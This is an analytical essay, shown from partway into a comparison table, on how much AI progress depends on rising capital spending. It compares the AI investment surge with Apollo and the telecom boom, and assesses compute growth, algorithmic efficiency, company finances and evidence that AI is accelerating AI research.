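| Radar, peak power of microwave tubes | Too few comparable tubes | 0.08 | Higher level, then slow growth | Low | Low, because the largest jump came before most of the money |
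| Heavy-lift rockets, largest payload | 0.96 | 0.01 | Stagnation | High | High for the Saturn V, though payloads had grown as fast before it |
| Optical fiber, commercial capacity | 0.26 | 0.23 | Level shift | High for the gain, medium for the later slope | Medium |
| Chip generations, density implied by feature size | 0.23 | 0.35 | Lasting rate change until about 2014 | High | Low |
| Bitcoin mining, energy efficiency | No data | 0.24 | Very large level shift | High | Low, because most of the gain came from specialized chips and existing processes |
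| DNA sequencing, genomes per dollar | 0.27 | 0.25 | Level shift | Medium, because it depends on the baseline | Low, because public spending was falling |

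## How much of AI progress depends on rising spending

AI's investment surge has not ended, so nobody can yet compare the trends before and after it. But analysts can split AI progress into rising spending, chip performance per dollar and better training methods, and estimate how much would remain if spending stopped rising. Rising spending directly accounts for roughly a third to a half of the current pace. If better methods themselves depend on ever more computing power, spending's share could reach three-quarters.

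### How fast the inputs grow

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that cost growth by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, well within Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold for training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth. In the fastest supercomputers, by contrast, bigger budgets explain only a small part of the long-term gain in speed.

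| Input | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 | 1.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 | 4 to 8 months |

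Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these. It measures how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability, thanks to better algorithms or training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold. That estimate is based on the models that reached a given level with the least training compute, so it describes how fast followers catch up more than how fast the leaders advance.

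Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It measures how much compute older methods would have needed to produce the same model. If efficiency grows threefold a year, rising spending accounts for 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the share is 32%.

### Capital expenditure from 2023 to 2027

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy most of the equipment. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports from the companies' latest results that they now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash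 flow under scrutiny*).

| Year | Capital expenditure | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | roughly $160 billion (five companies, from the trend) | |
| 2024 | $251 billion | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.66 |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (company plans) | 1.75 |
| 2027 | about $1 trillion (Fitzgerald's forecast) | 1.4 |

The 2023 figure is an estimate for a slightly different group of companies, made by running a later growth trend backward. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle to the four and finds that capital spending grew 70% a year, which would bring the total to $770 billion in 2026.

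Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion this year, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

None of the four companies has published a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. That would be a record, but spending would grow by less than 40%, about half this year's rate, so computing power would also grow more slowly.

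### If spending stays flat or falls by half

If companies hold their training budgets at the 2026 level, the largest training run can grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, and a gain that now takes one year will take four. If budgets instead fall by half, as chipmakers' capital spending did between 2000 and 2002, next year's largest run will be a quarter smaller than this year's. Better chips will take about 1.7 years to make up for the cut.

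The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing in both cases, because old chips keep working alongside new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 equaled about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times the total a year earlier. If sales in 2026 provide 2.5 times as much computing power as sales in 2025, the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. The table continues from there, in millions of H100s, with each year's growth factor in parentheses.

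| End of year | Spending grows about 70% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves in 2027, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 (2.6) | 103 (1.9) | 78 (1.5) |
| 2028 | 345 (2.5) | 177 (1.7) | 115 (1.5) |
| 2029 | 866 (2.5) | 287 (1.6) | 170 (1.5) |

Retiring older chips would barely reduce the total stock. Google expects its servers to last six years, and the chips sold before 2024 are equivalent to fewer than 2 million H100s. Even if chips stopped improving, the stock would keep growing under flat spending until 2031, when it would level off at the equivalent of about 200 million H100s.

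All of this assumes that performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year. Epoch AI's newsletter uses a historical figure closer to 30%. At that rate, every column but the first would grow more slowly, and the first would too unless spending rose faster. If buyers cut their spending by half, though, they would probably lose less than half of the computing power, because chips are scarce and lower demand would probably bring prices down. The price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026.

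A company can also enlarge its training runs faster than the world's stock of computing power grows by taking a bigger share of that stock. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working stock. In the newsletter's example, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the stock triples, hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than everyone else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the two are still pulling ahead, with OpenAI's spending on compute growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

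Each company could make a similar shift internally, since most of the compute OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went into experiments. If a company raised the share of its compute that goes into its largest training run from a tenth to half, the run would become five times larger, which is one year of growth on the old trend. The company could do this only once, and it would have much less compute left for experiments.

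Growth at the present rate is therefore hard to sustain even with generous budgets. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require capital expenditure to grow about 2.7-fold a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, a little under a fifth of today's world economy.

### Whether better algorithms would keep coming

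How much a flat budget would slow AI itself depends largely on algorithmic efficiency. The table gives the yearly growth factor of effective compute.

| Current growth of efficiency | Spending keeps rising | Flat spending, efficiency unaffected | Flat spending, efficiency slows as much as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 16 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 a year | 52 | 15 | 2.6 |

If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, a company could halve its training budget and still double its effective compute the next year. In the last column, progress measured on a logarithmic scale falls to a quarter of its current rate.

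There are two reasons to expect efficiency to slow. The first is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses essentially the formula that Jones applied to transistors, with compute for experiments as the research effort. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of that compute. Earlier work on OpenAI estimated this ratio at about 0.95, so slower growth in experiment compute would cause an almost equal slowdown in algorithmic efficiency.

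The other reason is that some inventions save more compute in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others in the literature add less than another tenfold. Much of the rest came from a few inventions whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed by the older LSTM design 6-fold in a training run of $10^{15}$ operations and 26-fold in one of $3 \times 10^{16}$. If companies stopped making training runs larger, this kind of gain would stop growing too.

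Ho finds this evidence suggestive but not decisive. The experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, while the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may matter more than algorithms. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text written by other models. One early example, DistilBERT, learned from a larger model and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. This was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model, so the method helps companies that are catching up more than those in the lead.

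Recent models are better evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and GPT-5 is clearly the stronger model. Ho also observes that models improved a great deal in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute. But the companies' total compute was growing about fourfold a year in this period, and they could use the extra chips for experiments. These cases don't show how much algorithms would improve if total compute also stopped growing.

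Companies might also respond to scarce compute by hiring more researchers. In a version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where people contribute about two-thirds of research effort, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. AI systems that do research themselves could change this result, but the model leaves them out.

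### Time horizons if compute slows

Effective compute is an input, but people care about what models can do. One measure of this is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

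Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. Since both grew steadily, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. By the same rule, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to about 29.

In OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. The model projects that an AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown delays an 80% success rate on such tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

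As with Wright's law, two steady exponential trends can fit each other well without one causing the other. To test the link, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons nearly three times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the claim that more compute lengthens time horizons when algorithms stay the same. The comparison did not test whether more compute also leads to better algorithms, which matters just as much for the forecast.

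The line also bends slightly at the top, which suggests diminishing returns. Including them lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up for part of the loss.

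### The acceleration since 2024

Growth in time horizons has sped up, and so has growth in broader measures of ability. If time horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, they could have sped up only if compute growth had too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. It also finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The highest score on the index rose about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterward, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

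In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported a more careful test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, measured how well each curve predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to ordinary models and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

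Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the new growth rate is uncertain. The three measures that sped up also consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, which companies can easily train for and whose answers a computer can check. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

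The old pace is also uncertain. Epoch AI's latest figures are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The slower trend starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, which scored 13 points more than the GPT-3.5 Turbo of that June. Over the following year the record rose by just 0.3 points. Starting right after such a large jump makes the trend look slow, so the earlier estimate of 8 points a year may be a fairer baseline. The faster pace has held up well so far. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, 29 points above the first reasoning model of two years before.

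Faster growth of inputs does not explain the acceleration very well. As far as outsiders can tell, training compute stayed on its earlier trend, and capital expenditure kept growing about 70% a year. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Chips sold in 2023 may have contributed to the acceleration after a delay, since companies needed time to install them and learn to use them.

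The new method better explains the acceleration. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and companies began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the results. They could quickly increase the compute for this, and for letting models think longer, because they had used little for either before. Once these uses take up a large part of a company's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total. The acceleration could then prove temporary, even though a new method started it. Two years of steady progress at the faster pace is too short a period to tell.

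### Two forecasts of a slowdown

As early as 2022, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the growth of training compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown "may have already begun", because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused congestion in the communication between processors. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model of 2012, an average growth of 5.3-fold a year.

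The slowdown CSET forecast did not happen, and compute has grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020, almost exactly the old rate. CSET was right that training would become very expensive, but it underestimated how much companies would pay. Its mistake is a good reason to distrust arguments that a certain sum is too large for anyone to spend, but it doesn't show that compute could keep growing without more spending.

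Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in AI compute would slow as investments got larger. Investors don't want to risk a thousandfold increase in spending at once, so they might increase it tenfold, see what the resulting models earn and then decide again. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. On average, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI's compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

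So far spending has sped up instead. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies have also committed to further spending before seeing results. By the end of September 2026, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases. Construction has been faster than expected too. In its argument, Epoch AI assumed that Hyperion, a Meta data center in Louisiana, would open in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to reach the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

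Yet long construction times may be starting to slow the growth of data centers. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and now stands at 1.5 million H100s. At that pace it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, would mean a doubling only every eleven months. A company could still announce a bigger site, but one that large usually takes about two years to build, and January 2028 is little more than a year away. Microsoft has already cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers are delivering data center capacity late. Growth in newly sold computing power may also be slowing further, though Epoch AI cannot yet tell this apart from an ordinary lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

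## How the AI investment surge differs from earlier ones

Slow construction may be starting to limit the growth of AI data centers, but construction delays did not end any of the earlier surges. Apollo reached its goal, and the telecom companies ran out of lenders. If the AI surge ended, how much progress continued would depend partly on who had been paying, how much of what the money bought stayed useful, and whether AI could take over some of the research that the money now pays for.

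### Who pays for AI

In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required," according to The Planetary Society. AI spending has no comparable endpoint. Companies pay for it in the hope of profit, and their customers already cover part of the cost.

OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. It had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. That implies a target of about $62 billion, so OpenAI had planned to grow 25% in two months, or almost fourfold a year. This was roughly its earlier pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of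 an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold.

Two months of flat revenue after a poorly received model are weak evidence that demand for AI has run out. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and some customers may have moved to competitors. But the company can't afford a long pause in growth. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a loss of $13.5 billion, presumably without the adjustments. By either figure, revenue covered a little under half of the company's costs.

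OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. Forlini reports that it has $130 billion, enough to last almost three years at that rate. But it is struggling to raise another $20 billion, even after lowering its valuation. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale ever, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above the offering price. Investors still seem to be backing AI companies, but more selectively.

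Most of the money for data centers comes from large companies that earn profits from advertising, online shopping or software. The telecom boom was also privately funded, but it relied heavily on young carriers that borrowed to build. Some AI builders are weaker too, but xAI and four smaller data-center companies together spent only $38 billion in 2025, a tenth as much as the five largest spenders, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

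Even the big companies are taking on heavy obligations. Oracle started a $50 billion financing program in February 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Oracle's capital expenditure will reach $105 billion in 2027, more than the $90 billion of revenue the company expects for its 2027 fiscal year. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, over twice as much as nine months earlier. Like a loan, a lease commits a company to fixed payments. Wachter and Wachter think the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their spending.

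The companies building data centers also depend on the AI developers. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending relies partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Amazon could lose a customer for data centers it had already started building.

Share prices show that investors have begun to worry. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). On December 4, the news about OpenAI's revenue and a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive helped push Nvidia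 down 8%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. These losses are still small compared with those after March 2000, when the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters in two and a half years. They matter more to companies like OpenAI that need new investors every year than to those that can build from their own profits.

### Spending as a share of GDP

The table shows each surge's yearly spending as a share of that year's American GDP, with both in the prices of the time. Apollo's peak of about $42 billion in today's money was converted back to 1966 prices. The telecom share and the AI figures come from Wachter and Wachter, and the AI figures cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

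| Surge | Yearly spending | US GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1966 peak | $3.4 billion | $815 billion | 0.4% |
| Telecom, peak around 2000 | about $150 billion | $10.3 trillion | 1.5% |
| AI, 2025 | $381 billion | $30.5 trillion | 1.2% |
| AI, 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | $31.5 trillion | 2.4% |
| AI, 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | $32.4 trillion | 3.4% |

Apollo was by far the smallest surge. Its total cost over 14 years was about 3% of one year's mid-1960s GDP, while the five companies will have spent 4.4% of a year's GDP between 2024 and 2026.

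AI spending has probably passed the telecom peak, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. The AI totals include data centers abroad and non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses. If these made up more than a third of the 2026 total, AI's share would be no higher than telecom's. That is possible, since the same companies already spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. But the telecom figure also includes ordinary spending on telephone networks, so a fair comparison would subtract that too.

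*Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, tracks all American investment in equipment and in intellectual property such as software. This investment peaked at 11.5% of GDP in 2000 and was only slightly lower in early 2026. Its recent rise has been about as fast as the rise in the 1990s, but it started from a much higher level.

The size of a surge doesn't determine what follows it, since the small Apollo surge led to the longest stall. But a surge as large as AI's has less room to keep growing. If AI capital expenditure kept rising 70% a year while the economy grew 3%, it would pass 10% of GDP in 2029, nearly as much as all the investment that Li tracks. This would be affordable only if AI had become a large part of the economy by then. Wachter and Wachter consider this possible, with scenarios in which AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy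 in 2030.

### How sensible investors can build too much

Companies have to build data centers before they know how valuable AI will be. Li models this problem for any major new technology. The technology can raise productivity by some factor $A$, but only once companies have installed enough new equipment to make full use of it. Until then, output grows in proportion to capital:

$$Y=\begin{cases}K_0^{\alpha-1}K & \text{if } K<K^*\\ A\,K^{\alpha} & \text{if } K\ge K^*\end{cases}$$

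Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $K_0$ is initial capital, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly output normally responds to capital. The capital needed to exploit the technology fully is $K^*=A^{1/(1-\alpha)}K_0$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one-third and the technology can raise productivity by 50%. The economy then needs 84% more capital, but nobody knows that. When companies have installed 50% more and output has risen by 50%, they have learned only that the technology is worth at least a 31% gain. Encouraged, they expand by another 50%. They now have 22% more capital than they need, and they learn where the limit was only from the disappointing returns.

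In Li's model, investment accelerates if each success lowers the chance that the next 1% of improvement will be the last. A boom can then end in overcapacity even though every investor took that risk into account. In one of Li's examples, the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots. Li sees the unused fiber of 2001 as this kind of excess, and doesn't think the risk of another glut is necessarily a reason to hold back AI investment.

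Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on AI to infer what those companies must expect from it. Assuming the last dollar invested just breaks even, the spending projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, based on AI's effects on individual tasks, that it would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

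Wachter and Wachter's method takes for granted that the companies are right. Applied to the telecom boom in 2000, it would have implied that demand for capacity was about to soar. It is more useful for showing how much investment can depend on hope. In the simplest version of their model, a chance $p$ that productivity will jump by a factor $e^{\xi}$ multiplies the capital a company wants by

$$\left[(1-p)+p\,e^{(1-\alpha)\xi}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

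Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance, in each of the next few years, of another jump as large as the first. With $\alpha$ again at one-third, that chance justifies 78% more capital than the technology needs today. If the jump doesn't come and companies stop expecting one, they will have far too many data centers, even though AI works as well as before.

In both models, productivity stays at its new, higher level after investment falls, so the one-time gain in what the economy can produce would remain after a bust. Neither model can be used to determine whether the investment would also speed up later inventions, because in both, improvements in the technology come from outside the model.

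### What would remain if spending stopped

Li assumes for simplicity that capital never wears out. This assumption suits optical fiber better than AI chips, which Google expects to use for about six years. A chip can become uneconomic well before it breaks. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, new chips will offer 3.3 times as much performance for the same money in three years, and 11 times as much in six. The owner of an old chip will still run it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, as bitcoin miners do with old machines.

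The assumed lifetime of AI chips has a large effect on reported profits. A company that spreads $100 billion worth of chips over six years records an expense of about $17 billion a year. If the chips are worth using for only three years, the true cost is about $33 billion a year. An AI business can therefore look profitable for several years and still fail to earn back what it spent.

If nobody bought another AI chip after 2026 and each chip lasted six years, about 87% of the world's AI computing power would still be in use at the end of 2030, because companies bought nearly all of the chips in 2025 and 2026. All the chips would be gone by the end of 2032, or by the end of 2029 if they lasted three years.

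Spending is unlikely to stop completely, and maintaining the same amount of computing power would be fairly cheap. If chips kept improving at the present rate, replacing everything bought in 2026 would cost about one-eleventh of the original price in 2032. If they improved by only 30% a year, it would cost about a fifth. Even a deep cut in spending could therefore leave computing power at its new level. The main risk is that chipmakers might also cut their research if AI orders collapsed, although their two-year cycle continued through the crash of 2001.

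Buildings, power lines and chip factories last much longer than the chips. A company that takes over a bankrupt rival's data center could fill it with newer chips, much as carriers put new equipment on old fiber. It would pay only for the chips and perhaps better cooling, and would avoid years of construction. Chip factories can also make processors for phones and cars, so they have more alternative customers than the Saturn V's factories did.

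How much of the know-how will outlast the AI surge is harder to judge. The Radiation Laboratory published its methods after the war, while AI companies keep many of theirs secret. Even so, researchers change employers, and later developers have repeatedly matched earlier models with far less computing power. A trained model is also easier to preserve than a workforce, because it is a file that costs almost nothing to store and keeps its capabilities. Lockheed's factory, by contrast, apparently lost skills when it laid people off. But a stored model can't improve itself unless somebody pays for the chips to run it.

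### AI that speeds up AI research

A better AI system can write code and run experiments to help develop its successor, whereas a better rocket doesn't help engineers design the next one. If AI systems helped enough with this work, the faster pace of progress caused by the surge could last after spending stopped growing.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which evaluated Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training, staffing and unreleased models. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it did so because the material could speed up other AI developers.

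METR estimates that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

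The models may have made a single jump and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. Newer, unreleased models' scores make this less plausible, but outsiders can't test those models.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of the tests.

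The acceleration therefore seems fairly likely, but the estimate of how much of it is due to AI rests mostly on METR's judgment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had reason to welcome the result. But METR took no payment, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, believes Anthropic has already crossed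 it. In its amended share-sale filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

The amount of code written provides a separate check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. In one model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work got no faster, total output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. If a line written by AI is worth half as much as an older one, the factor falls to 2. Research also needs chips for experiments, and if these matter as much as the researchers' work and the number of chips is fixed, 2.8 times the work speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.7.

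Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, around the time of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

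A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the two statements don't have to conflict. A laboratory needs ever more research effort just to keep its pace, so AI could supply much of that effort while the trend stays straight.

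### Whether the faster pace could outlast the money

All of this evidence comes from a period when the leading companies' computing power was growing several-fold a year. METR found that training compute did not grow faster, but that does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Jones's formula for technological progress gives a rough condition. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI algorithms raises research effort by $\phi$ percent. With no other increase in effort, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency $A$ then follows

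$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\propto A^{\lambda\phi-\beta}$$

The pace lasts only if $\lambda\phi$ is at least as large as $\beta$. The earlier work on OpenAI estimated $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95, so $\phi$ would have to be at least about 1.05.

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the research work, which supplies two-thirds of research effort, and a fixed number of chips for experiments supplies the rest. To keep the pace from fading, each 1% improvement then has to increase the amount of research work by about 1.6%. Algorithms that need 1% less computing power let the same chips run about 1% more AI researchers, so the other 0.6% would have to come from each AI researcher doing better work. That is plausible, but the figure of 0.95 is so uncertain that the requirement could easily be much higher or lower. Even if the feedback fell short of the requirement, it would make the pace fade more slowly after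 a surge.

People are still an important bottleneck. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research could go at most five times as fast.

Experiments are another constraint because testing an idea in a large model can take weeks or months, however quickly an AI system generates it. AI may also improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but research often requires choosing a question before anyone knows how to check the answer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of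 the individual bottlenecks.
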